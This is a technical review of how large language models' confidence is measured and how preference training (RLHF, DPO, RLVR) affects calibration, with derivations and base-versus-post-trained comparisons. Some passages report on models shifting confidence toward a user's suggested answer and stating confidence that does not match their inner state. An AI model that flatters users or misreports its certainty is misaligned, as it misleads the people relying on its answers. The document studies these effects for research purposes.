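The argument applies to sampling confidence too, because a model that always gives its best answer will say "A" in ten samples out of ten. The model can then report the 0.8 only by stating it. Christiano expected stated confidence to be much worse than a base model's token probabilities, and about equally good before and after preference training.

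### Three replies to Christiano

One participant replied that the two probabilities would stay together if the reward amounted to a proper scoring rule on factual questions. This works only if the reward depends on the probability itself, but ordinary preference training scores the reply the model wrote. If a correct reply earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model with 0.8 confidence in A earns an average of 0.80 by always saying A. If it says A only 80% of the time, it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So even with a perfectly factual reward, the model does best by always giving the likelier answer. If the model states its confidence as a number in its reply, a proper scoring rule can apply to that number, and 0.8 would be the best number to write. The probability of the letter A would still go to 1. Christiano agreed that real reward models probably don't score stated numbers properly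 either, because they make poor quantitative trade-offs.

The same participant granted that the separation might be harmless if people could recover good probabilities by asking for them, but still saw value in probabilities that training directly pushes towards calibration. That seems right, because a base model's loss covers every token probability, whereas a judge comparing two replies may prefer the one that sounds surer. In the tests by Terranova and colleagues, token probability was better calibrated than stated percentages on multiple-choice questions, even though many of the models had been post-trained.

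Another participant noticed that the finished GPT-4 was much better calibrated between 10 and 40 per cent than between 60 and 90 per cent, and said that Christiano's account did not explain this. Pure answer-picking doesn't explain it either, because it would put every probability near 0 or 1 and leave the middle of the figure empty.

Partial answer-picking explains the figure better. Suppose that post-training sharpens the probabilities as a temperature of 0.5 would, by squaring them and rescaling. Four options with calibrated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would then get 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. The leading option is now 19 points too high, while the runner-up is only 5 points too low. Sharpening therefore produces the same kind of unevenness as the figure, with small errors near 0.25 and large ones higher up. This doesn't prove that sharpening happened to GPT-4, but it can be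 tested. If sharpening is the only cause of the miscalibration, a single fitted temperature should restore calibration.

### Do models have credences?

Christiano's argument assumes that the model has an internal confidence of 0.8, whatever it says. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about this assumption.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. "The model is 75 per cent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about a film, so it can't be shorthand for the probability that one token follows another. If it referred only to a useful number that someone can extract from the model, it would not matter whether the model was merely imitating a well-calibrated person, yet Lin and colleagues, among others, treat such imitation as a kind of dishonesty.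 The claim is about what researchers mean, and a user who only wants to know which answers to check can use any number that predicts errors, whether or not it is a credence.

The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, and the same kind of state in machines as in people. The most promising evidence is that credences might explain what models can do. For instance, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may only have picked up statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also predict better than chance, from a model's internal activations, whether a statement is true. That shows the activations contain information about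 truth, but not that the model believes anything. Keeling and Street point out that the prediction would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measures may not track them. The objections differ for each measure.

Stated confidence comes from random sampling, so the same model might report 75 per cent once and 90 per cent the next time. This is the weakest of their objections, because an evaluator can average many reports or always take the most probable token, and neither makes the report more trustworthy. They also raise a more serious worry, that models learn to mimic how people talk about their own mental states.

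The problem with **sampling confidence** is that it depends on the evaluator's settings. Almost any model will keep giving the same answer if the temperature is low or if it samples only from the few most probable tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, since that matches training, but they still see no established reason why a credence of 0.8 should appear as eight matching answers out of ten. Christiano's argument suggests it may not after preference training, because the probabilities at temperature 1 then describe what the model tends to say and no longer predict text.

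**Token probabilities** are assigned to words, so getting a model's credence in a proposition from them requires a conversion rule. Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with these invented probabilities: "Yes" 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12, and 0.03 for irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.60. Adding "Sure" gives 0.70, and dividing that by the total for yes and no answers gives 0.70/0.85, or 0.82. All three methods leave out the 0.12 on "Probably", which also expresses an opinion about the film, because there is no obvious way to combine it with the rest. Using lettered options avoids most of this problem, but rewording the question still changes the probabilities.

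### When an inner state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for belief inside the model because the model's behaviour is poor evidence. An experimenter can pay a person according to the Brier score, which makes honest reports the most profitable. Nobody can pay a language model this way, and it's unclear whether money would motivate it. Reinforcement learning can reward a model's reports using a proper scoring rule, but the training changes the model, so good reports afterwards don't show what the model believed before.

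They propose four standards, each of which an inner state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should be right about settled facts that the model had every chance to learn. If it comes in degrees, it should do well on a proper scoring rule.
- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
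- **Uniformity.** The same state should represent truth across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its output. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

Accuracy alone does not show that a classifier reads truth from a model's activations. One that other researchers had trained for this was right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a classifier that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be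 about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

By these standards, all three measures of confidence are outputs that may or may not reflect a belief, rather than beliefs themselves. Token probability can be accurate on lettered multiple-choice questions but does badly on coherence, because it varied a lot with the prompt in Kim and Kang's tests. Sampling confidence groups answers by meaning, so it can handle rewording in the answer but not in the question. Stated confidence is easy to test for coherence, because an evaluator can ask for the probability of a claim and of its negation and check that they add up to 100 per cent.

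Passing that test would not show that the number reflects the internal state behind the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives stricter conditions for introspection. A model's description of its state must be accurate and must change if the state changes. The state must also affect the description internally, so a model that reports low confidence because it has read its own hesitant answer does not qualify.

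There is some evidence that models use their own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their token confidence had been low. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activations lowered the abstention rate, and adding a "low confidence" pattern raised it.

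This is weaker evidence for a belief about the answer than it first appears, because the researchers built the pattern by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with cases in which it barely did. The pattern may therefore partly represent readiness to abstain, in which case adding it would change whether the model abstained, whatever the model believed. Another result is more relevant to the choice of measure. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer inner state.

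### Faithful confidence and accurate confidence

Stated confidence can have two virtues. It is accurate if it matches the facts, in the sense of calibration, and it is faithful if it matches the model's inner confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define a score for the faithfulness of a response with n assertions:

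faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ |decᵢ − confᵢ|

Here decᵢ is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give assertion i from its wording alone. Inner confidence, confᵢ, is the share of the model's fresh answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. If a model writes "I think he was born in 1961", a reader might give that a probability of 0.7, which is its decisiveness. If 18 of 20 fresh answers do not contradict it, inner confidence is 0.9 and faithfulness is 0.8.

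A model can be perfectly faithful and still badly overconfident. Yona and colleagues imagine one that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Suppose it answers 100 questions, calls every answer certain, and would give the same answers each time it was asked. Its decisiveness and inner confidence are both 1, so its faithfulness is 1. If only 40 of the answers are right, its calibration error is 0.60. To match its accuracy, the model would have to say it was 40 per cent sure of answers it gives every time.

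Something similar happens in real models. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on very hard expert questions, and it answered 6 per cent correctly. The average decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.68 and its average token-based confidence was 0.73, so the two measures were close to each other but far above its accuracy. Because these averages cover all the reasoning steps, including some that may have been correct, they overstate how wrong the confidence was.

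A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated but unfaithful to its inner confidence. Suppose another model has inner confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.3 on 50 others, of which it gets 15 right. Its stated confidence is 0.6 on every question. This is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 answers are right, but it differs from the inner confidence by 0.3 on every question, so faithfulness is 0.70. If the model reported 0.9 and 0.3 instead, it would be both calibrated and faithful.

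Faithfulness and accuracy conflict in the conspiracy case because the model's inner confidence is miscalibrated. When inner confidence is calibrated, as in the second case, a faithful report is also accurate. Developers can try to get both by correcting the confidence before putting it into words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's confidence to calibrate it, then has a language model rewrite the answer to match the adjusted confidence.

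### Is faithfulness the better goal?

Yona and colleagues give two main reasons to prefer wording that matches a model's inner uncertainty. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which gives the user no information, whereas its inner uncertainty is in principle always available to it. And in a case like the conspiracy model, calibrated wording would misrepresent the model's inner state.

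Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) extend this argument in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, proposing that models give doubtful answers with an honest hedge instead of withholding them. They cite studies in which confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that cuts its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by declining to answer must discard 52 per cent of its correct answers. At 0.85, it still loses about 28 per cent. They call the remaining errors, where the model is confident but wrong, "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

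Hedging keeps correct answers that a refusal would withhold, but it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones any better. If a model's internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, hedges that copy it have the same AUROC. The user then has to decide which answers to trust, with the same limited information.

A deeper problem is that the two halves of the faithfulness score measure different things. Decisiveness is the reader's probability that a claim is true, while inner confidence is the model's tendency to repeat it. Yona, Geva and Matias suggest that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. Someone asking about two medicines will take it to mean that the answer is probably true. Even a user who learned the proposed meaning would need to know how often repeated answers are right, which is a question about calibration.

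Accuracy therefore matters more to the person asking, while faithfulness is more useful to developers because it helps them find the fault. If an overconfident model reports its inner confidence faithfully, that inner confidence is wrong, and better reporting won't help. If the report is unfaithful, the model may already contain better information. Sarfati and colleagues found this in a forecasting model, whose activations contained a well-calibrated signal that its stated probability did not reflect. They call the overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time.

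### How faithful current models are

The five GPT and Gemini models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 wrote no hedges when given an ordinary prompt, even when their repeated answers disagreed. The researchers scored each model by averaging its faithfulness over ten equal bands of inner confidence. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect and a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to inner confidence.

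Some uninformative strategies score above 0.5. If a model worded every answer so that readers took it as 50 per cent likely, its average distance from inner confidence would be 0.25 and its score would be 0.75, higher than the best result in the 2024 tests. A score between 0.7 and 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the model's hedging also changes with its confidence.

In the most direct attempt at a repair, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question, added a hedge to each answer to match how well it agreed with the others, and fine-tuned three models on the results. Scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79, and one model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three question sets. The best scores are only slightly above what constant hedging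 would earn. The hedges do vary in the example answers, though. The tuned model called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, but when asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have done so, which faithfully expresses low confidence in a guess but is a strange way to answer the question.

Faithfulness did not reliably rise with calibration in broader tests either. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on ten datasets. For nine of the models, faithfulness was only weakly correlated with ECE, with correlations between -0.25 and 0.25. For three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the correlation was about 0.5, so they tended to score as more faithful where their inner confidence matched the facts less well.

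A model that uses hedges in its own way can still be understood if it uses them consistently, for example if its "perhaps" reliably means 90 per cent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency by recording the average inner confidence behind each hedge and using these averages to predict confidence on new questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. A user who had learned what GPT-5's "perhaps" means in one subject would often misread it in another.

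All these results depend on how researchers measure inner confidence. Gani and colleagues compared several measures on the same reasoning texts. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when they based confidence on token probabilities and 0.10 when they based it on repeated sampling. The token-based measure has no natural upper limit, so they divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. A different divisor would change the faithfulness scores but affect the correlation much less.

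Most of this literature measures confidence by repeated sampling, which Christiano's argument puts in doubt. If a helpful model is 80 per cent confident in A and says "A" every time, its sampling confidence is 1. "Certainly A" then gets a higher faithfulness score than the more honest "80 per cent likely to be A", which loses 0.2. Evaluators check calibration against the facts, so they don't need to settle which inner state is the model's real confidence.

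## Theory: why next-word training calibrates and reward training need not

Christiano's argument starts from a base model whose probabilities are already calibrated. Calibration is unsurprising for lettered options, because the base model's loss is a proper scoring rule and the next token is the whole answer. Calibration on free-text answers is harder to explain, because nothing in training marks "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as the same answer.

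Nakkiran and colleagues have proposed a reason why a base model's sampling confidence should be calibrated anyway. They prove part of it and conjecture the rest.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

The account uses a function B that sorts every possible reply to a question into classes. B can be any sorting rule, but the useful one here groups replies by meaning, as sampling confidence does. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable class, and the model counts as right if the reference answer falls in that class. The model is calibrated with respect to B if its confidence matches how often it is right.

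If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, a simple adjustment lowers its loss. On every such question, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each reply in the largest class by the same factor, somewhat below 1, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, lowers its average loss.

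A few lines of algebra show why. Let c be the confidence, a the accuracy on questions with that confidence, and exp(t) the factor. Rescaling divides every probability by 1 − c + c × exp(t). The loss is the negative logarithm of the reference reply's probability, so the average change in loss is

log(1 − c + c × exp(t)) − a × t.

The slope of this expression in t is the adjusted confidence minus a. With no adjustment (t = 0), the slope is c − a. If c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no adjustment lowers the loss. If c and a differ, a small adjustment that moves the confidence towards a lowers the loss. In the example, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers the confidence from 0.70 to 0.60.

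Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a model is close to calibrated if and only if these adjustments can barely improve it.

### Why base training might leave no such improvement

A theorem that equates two properties does not show that any real model has either. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that base training has already taught a model any loss-lowering adjustment it could easily learn. They take this assumption from Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues, who proved something weaker: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks gives a model that those adjustments cannot improve. That result concerns the best network of a given size, which training may not find.

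The assumption is fairly modest, since it does not require the model to be the best possible overall. It would also explain why image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues tested, are often overconfident while base language models are not. Developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training while the loss on unseen images rises, whereas developers of language models watch the loss itself and stop before it rises.

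Some adjustments are easier to learn than others. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. If the first token is "Paris", the reply is almost certain to end up in the Paris class, so that token's probability should be multiplied by the full factor of 0.64. "Rome" should keep its weight. "The" could lead to either city, and if it leads to Paris 70 per cent of the time, its factor is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.75. The model then rescales all three. So at every point in a reply, the model needs to estimate how likely the reply is to end in its favoured class.

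Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the model can make the adjustment. This shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce one that does.

This leads to their main conjecture, that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers, grouped by meaning, before it writes the first token. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct. If it would answer "Paris" in 70 out of 100 samples, it only has to predict that 70% share. Researchers can therefore test the condition without an answer key by training a small add-on to predict the model's answers from the question alone.

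| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to having no loss-reducing adjustment of this kind | Proved |
| Base training leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with proof of a weaker result |
| A model that can predict its own answers can easily learn the adjustments | Conjectured, with proof that a small circuit can represent them |
| A base model that can predict its own answers in advance is calibrated | Conjectured from the steps above and supported by experiments |

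The conjecture covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Calibrating the probability of every possible answer at once would require far too many adjustments for a model to learn. The conjecture also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, because a model that predicts web text well may predict the misconceptions. To be calibrated separately on trivia and arithmetic, a model must be able to tell them apart, which is another form of the multicalibration condition.

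### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that base models will be calibrated on free-text questions when they answer directly, in either one word or a full sentence.

They also predict that RLHF, DPO and RLVR can break calibration. The theorem depends on the logarithmic loss, and these methods optimise other objectives. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the base model's loss, so by this reasoning it should damage calibration less.

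The last prediction is that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The researchers' experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, broadly agreed with all three predictions.

The weakest prediction is the one about reward training. A model may still be calibrated even if the reason to expect calibration is gone, and the argument doesn't predict whether any error would be overconfidence or underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues write of calibration in reward-trained models that "our theory does not preclude it". To find out what reward training does to a model's probabilities, one has to work out the optimum of the reward objective.

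### The optimum of reward training

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where KL measures the distance from the old model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on a known solution to this problem. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the old probability of reply y, p(y) the new one and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

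Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)].

Now define a candidate,

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[p\*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the first expression turns it into

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p\*(y)].

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the best p is p\*, which is the old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled.

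With two answers, Z cancels and the rule becomes

new odds = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose a base model gives A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent, the rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of the answer with the higher reward then rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. If A has the higher reward, its odds go from 1.5 to about 11, which is a split of 92/8. If B does, the split becomes 17/83.

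The effect on calibration depends on which answers the reward favours, so the formula does not make overconfidence inevitable. Take a hundred such questions, on 60 of which A is right. If the reward always favours A, the model still chooses A and is right 60 times, but its confidence is now 92 per cent. If the reward always favours B, the model chooses B with 83 per cent confidence and is right 40 times. If the reward always favours the correct answer and the model learns to tell the questions apart, it is right on all hundred but its average confidence is about 88 per cent, so it is underconfident.

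The adjustments in the theorem also multiply probabilities by a factor and rescale them. If the theory is right, base training ends when no simple adjustment of this kind would lower the loss further. Reward training then makes such an adjustment to increase reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum as an update on evidence, with the old probabilities as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the weight of the evidence. On this reading, a factor of 7.4 would be justified if the judges' approval were 7.4 times as likely when A is correct as when B is. But developers choose β to keep training under control, not to match the strength of the evidence, so the size of the update has no particular connection with how strongly the reward indicates which answer is correct.

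A smaller β means a larger update. With the same reward gap in favour of A, a β of 2 gives a 71/29 split, a β of 1 gives 80/20, and a β of 0.1 gives A more than 99.99 per cent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure towards one answer to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term only opposes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that a better optimiser would not help, because under common settings the target itself puts most of its probability on one kind of answer. When two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change, so an answer that the old model strongly preferred keeps its lead.

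### When one temperature can undo the damage

Some rewards change the probabilities in exactly the way that a lower temperature would. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that human judges favour familiar, predictable text, and they use the base model's own log-probability as a measure of how predictable a reply is. If part of the reward is α × log p₀(y), then

exp(α log p₀(y) / β) = p₀(y)^(α/β),

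and multiplying by the old probability gives p₀(y)^(1 + α/β). Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling is temperature scaling. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 2.5, and a 60/40 split becomes 73/27. Dividing the new log-probabilities by 2.5 restores 60/40, and it does the same for every other question, whatever its original split. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 worked in practice for a model trained on human feedback.

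To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still found the more predictable reply more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure predictability. This is good evidence that the bias exists but weaker evidence about the exponent, because the researchers fitted α to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

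The match with temperature is exact only among replies of equal merit. This condition suits jokes and stories, and Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why models keep telling the same ones. On a factual question, one answer is better than the others, and the reward for being right adds a second factor that is not a power of the old probability.

That second factor may still leave the change mostly reversible. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, β is 0.5, and the model cannot tell which of its 60/40 questions it has wrong. Answer A then earns 0.6 on average and answer B earns 0.4, and this gap of 0.2 moves the split to 69/31. On questions that start at 90/10, the gap is 0.8 and the split becomes 98/2. A temperature of 2 brings the first group back to 60 per cent and the second to 87. A purely factual reward therefore makes the model overconfident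 on questions it can't resolve, but a single temperature corrects most of the error.

When answers are free text, the power applies to each wording separately, not to the total probability of each meaning. Suppose the 60 per cent for A consists of ten wordings with 6 per cent each, while the 40 per cent for B is a single wording. Squaring gives each wording of A a weight of 0.0036, or 0.036 together, and gives B 0.16. After rescaling, A has 18 per cent and B has 82. Sharpening has switched the model's top answer from A to B, and no temperature applied to the grouped confidences can switch it back.

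Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, describe growing evidence that RLVR mainly concentrates probability on lines of reasoning that the base model already produces. But when they trained a base model directly to match a power of its own distribution, the gains were noisy and depended on the model and the task. They concluded that sharpening helps by picking out likely texts, and that matching the exact power distribution is not a worthwhile goal. If RLVR also picks out likely texts without exactly matching a power distribution, a single temperature would undo it only approximately.

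**Style and agreement.** A reward for style or for agreeing with the user behaves differently because it does not depend on the old probabilities. Suppose the reward adds 1 for whichever answer the user suggests, with β at 0.5. If the user suggests A, a 60/40 split between A and B becomes 92/8, and undoing that takes a temperature of 5.9. A 90/10 split becomes 98.5/1.5, which takes a temperature of 1.9 to undo. If the user suggests B instead, the 60/40 split becomes 17/83, and no temperature can make A the more likely answer again, because temperature never changes the order of two options.

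Someone who knew what the reward had favoured, and by how much, could divide the factor out and recover the original confidence, but developers seldom know this. Tests also tend to miss the problem, because a bias towards agreement has no effect on a benchmark question that contains no suggestion from the user.

There is evidence that real rewards have such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models rely too heavily on superficial features of replies and traced this to quirks in the preference data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which models trained with RLHF shifted their confidence towards the user's beliefs. They also cite work in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

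Two further findings are hard to explain by sharpening alone. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that base models and their chat versions had the same most probable token in only 48 per cent of cases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely. More than 94 per cent of calls gave the same option, and on some prompts the log-probabilities of the options differed by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Even if a base model had preferred one option by 2 to 1, sharpening would need an exponent of about 20 to produce that gap.

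*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a temperature fitted to a preference-trained model in one domain does not carry over to another. Rewarding a mixture of correctness, familiarity and style would have this effect, because the balance among them would differ between domains.

### Preference collapse

Preference training can also make a model favour a reply more strongly than the judges do. If 51 per cent of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that only maximises reward will give A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear from the model's output.

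The KL term prevents this only in part. In the standard model of preferences, the odds that a judge prefers A to B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). When β is 1, this is also the factor in the formula for the optimum, so

new odds = old odds × judges' odds.

If 80 per cent of judges prefer A and the old model gives it 60 per cent, the new model's odds for A are 1.5 × 4 = 6, or 86 per cent. The new model matches the judges only if the old one gave the two replies equal probability. If the old model gave A 99 per cent and the judges are evenly divided, A stays at 99 per cent. Xiao and colleagues stress that this mismatch occurs even with a perfect reward model. In their experiments, the old model's probabilities for pairs of replies were mostly close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the replies differed in length and longer texts have much lower probabilities.

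Their remedy replaces the KL term with one that rewards spread-out probabilities, so the optimum no longer depends on the old model and the new probabilities match the judges' proportions. Applied directly, it made one small model write gibberish, because nonsensical replies vastly outnumber sensible ones and the reward model had not learned to reject them. A version restricted to replies that were reasonably likely under the old model avoided this and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 to 41 per cent.

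A model that matched the judges' preferences could still be miscalibrated about facts, because answers that 80 per cent of judges prefer are not necessarily right 80 per cent of the time.

DPO can overshoot further than RLHF when data are scarce, although the two have the same optimum given unlimited data and preferences that fit the standard model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer A to B, but only three have compared them. There is a 51 per cent chance that all three chose A, and with only one judge the result is always unanimous. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as A's log-probability rises relative to B's, so it approaches its minimum only as the gap grows to infinity and B's probability falls to zero. Changing β does not prevent this,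 because β only multiplies the gap by a positive number.

In theory, RLHF has the same weakness, since a unanimous verdict implies an infinite difference in reward. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and allows the KL term to limit how far the model moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using the preference probability itself as the reward, which caps the reward gap at 1. With β at 0.5, training on unanimous judgments could then move a 60/40 split no further than 92/8. Real DPO runs stop long before the reward gap becomes infinite, so the argument shows the direction of the training's effect but not its size in a given model.

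DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule for predicting which reply a judge will choose. With enough data, comparing the new model's probabilities with those of its reference copy would give calibrated predictions of the judges' choices. But the new model's own probabilities, which evaluators read as its confidence, are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that collapse spreads from the replies in the training pairs to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This is plausible, but the theory does not establish it, because the formula gives the optimum for each prompt separately. How training on conversational replies changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question depends on how the network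 generalises.

### Rewards that would preserve calibration

Reward training need not destroy calibration. In the simplest example, the reward gives every answer to a factual question the same score, which leaves the model's probabilities for those answers unchanged. The model could then learn tone and format from its judges without changing its confidence in facts, provided the network handled the two separately.

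Another remedy is to change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On the 60/40 questions that a model cannot tell apart, a reward of 1 for a correct answer averages 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the probabilities would settle at a calibrated 60/40. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) keeps the usual reward for correctness and adds a second that favours correct samples that agree with the model's other samples and wrong samples that disagree with them.

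As Christiano pointed out, however, calibrated sampling conflicts with helpfulness, because a model whose samples split 60/40 gives its second-best answer 40% of the time. Stated confidence avoids this conflict, but Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not cover it, and the formula for the optimum covers it only if the reward depends on whether the stated number is accurate.

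## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

In theory, training on rewards can make a model overconfident or underconfident, or leave its calibration unchanged, depending on what the reward favours. Many researchers study what happens in practice by comparing the base and post-trained versions of a model that a developer has released. A few run a training stage themselves and change one part of it. This gives better evidence about causes, but the models are usually small.

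### Released pairs on multiple-choice questions

OpenAI published the best-known comparison in 2023, for GPT-4. It used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects with four options each. ECE was 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

The 0.074 is also lower than the usual scoring would give, because OpenAI counted the model's probability for every option, including those it rejected. Suppose a model always puts probability 1 on its chosen option and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its ECE is 0.20 if only the chosen answers count. Counting all four options lowers the ECE to 0.10, because the rejected ones have a confidence of 0 and are right about 7 per cent of the time.

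Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lose much more calibration. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared seven pairs of models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, each pair being one model before and after post-training, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They then tried to recover the lost calibration by blending the weights of the two versions.

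| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

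After post-training, accuracy changed by at most three points, rising in three pairs and falling in four, but the models became far more confident and their ECE grew by a factor of 5 to 32.

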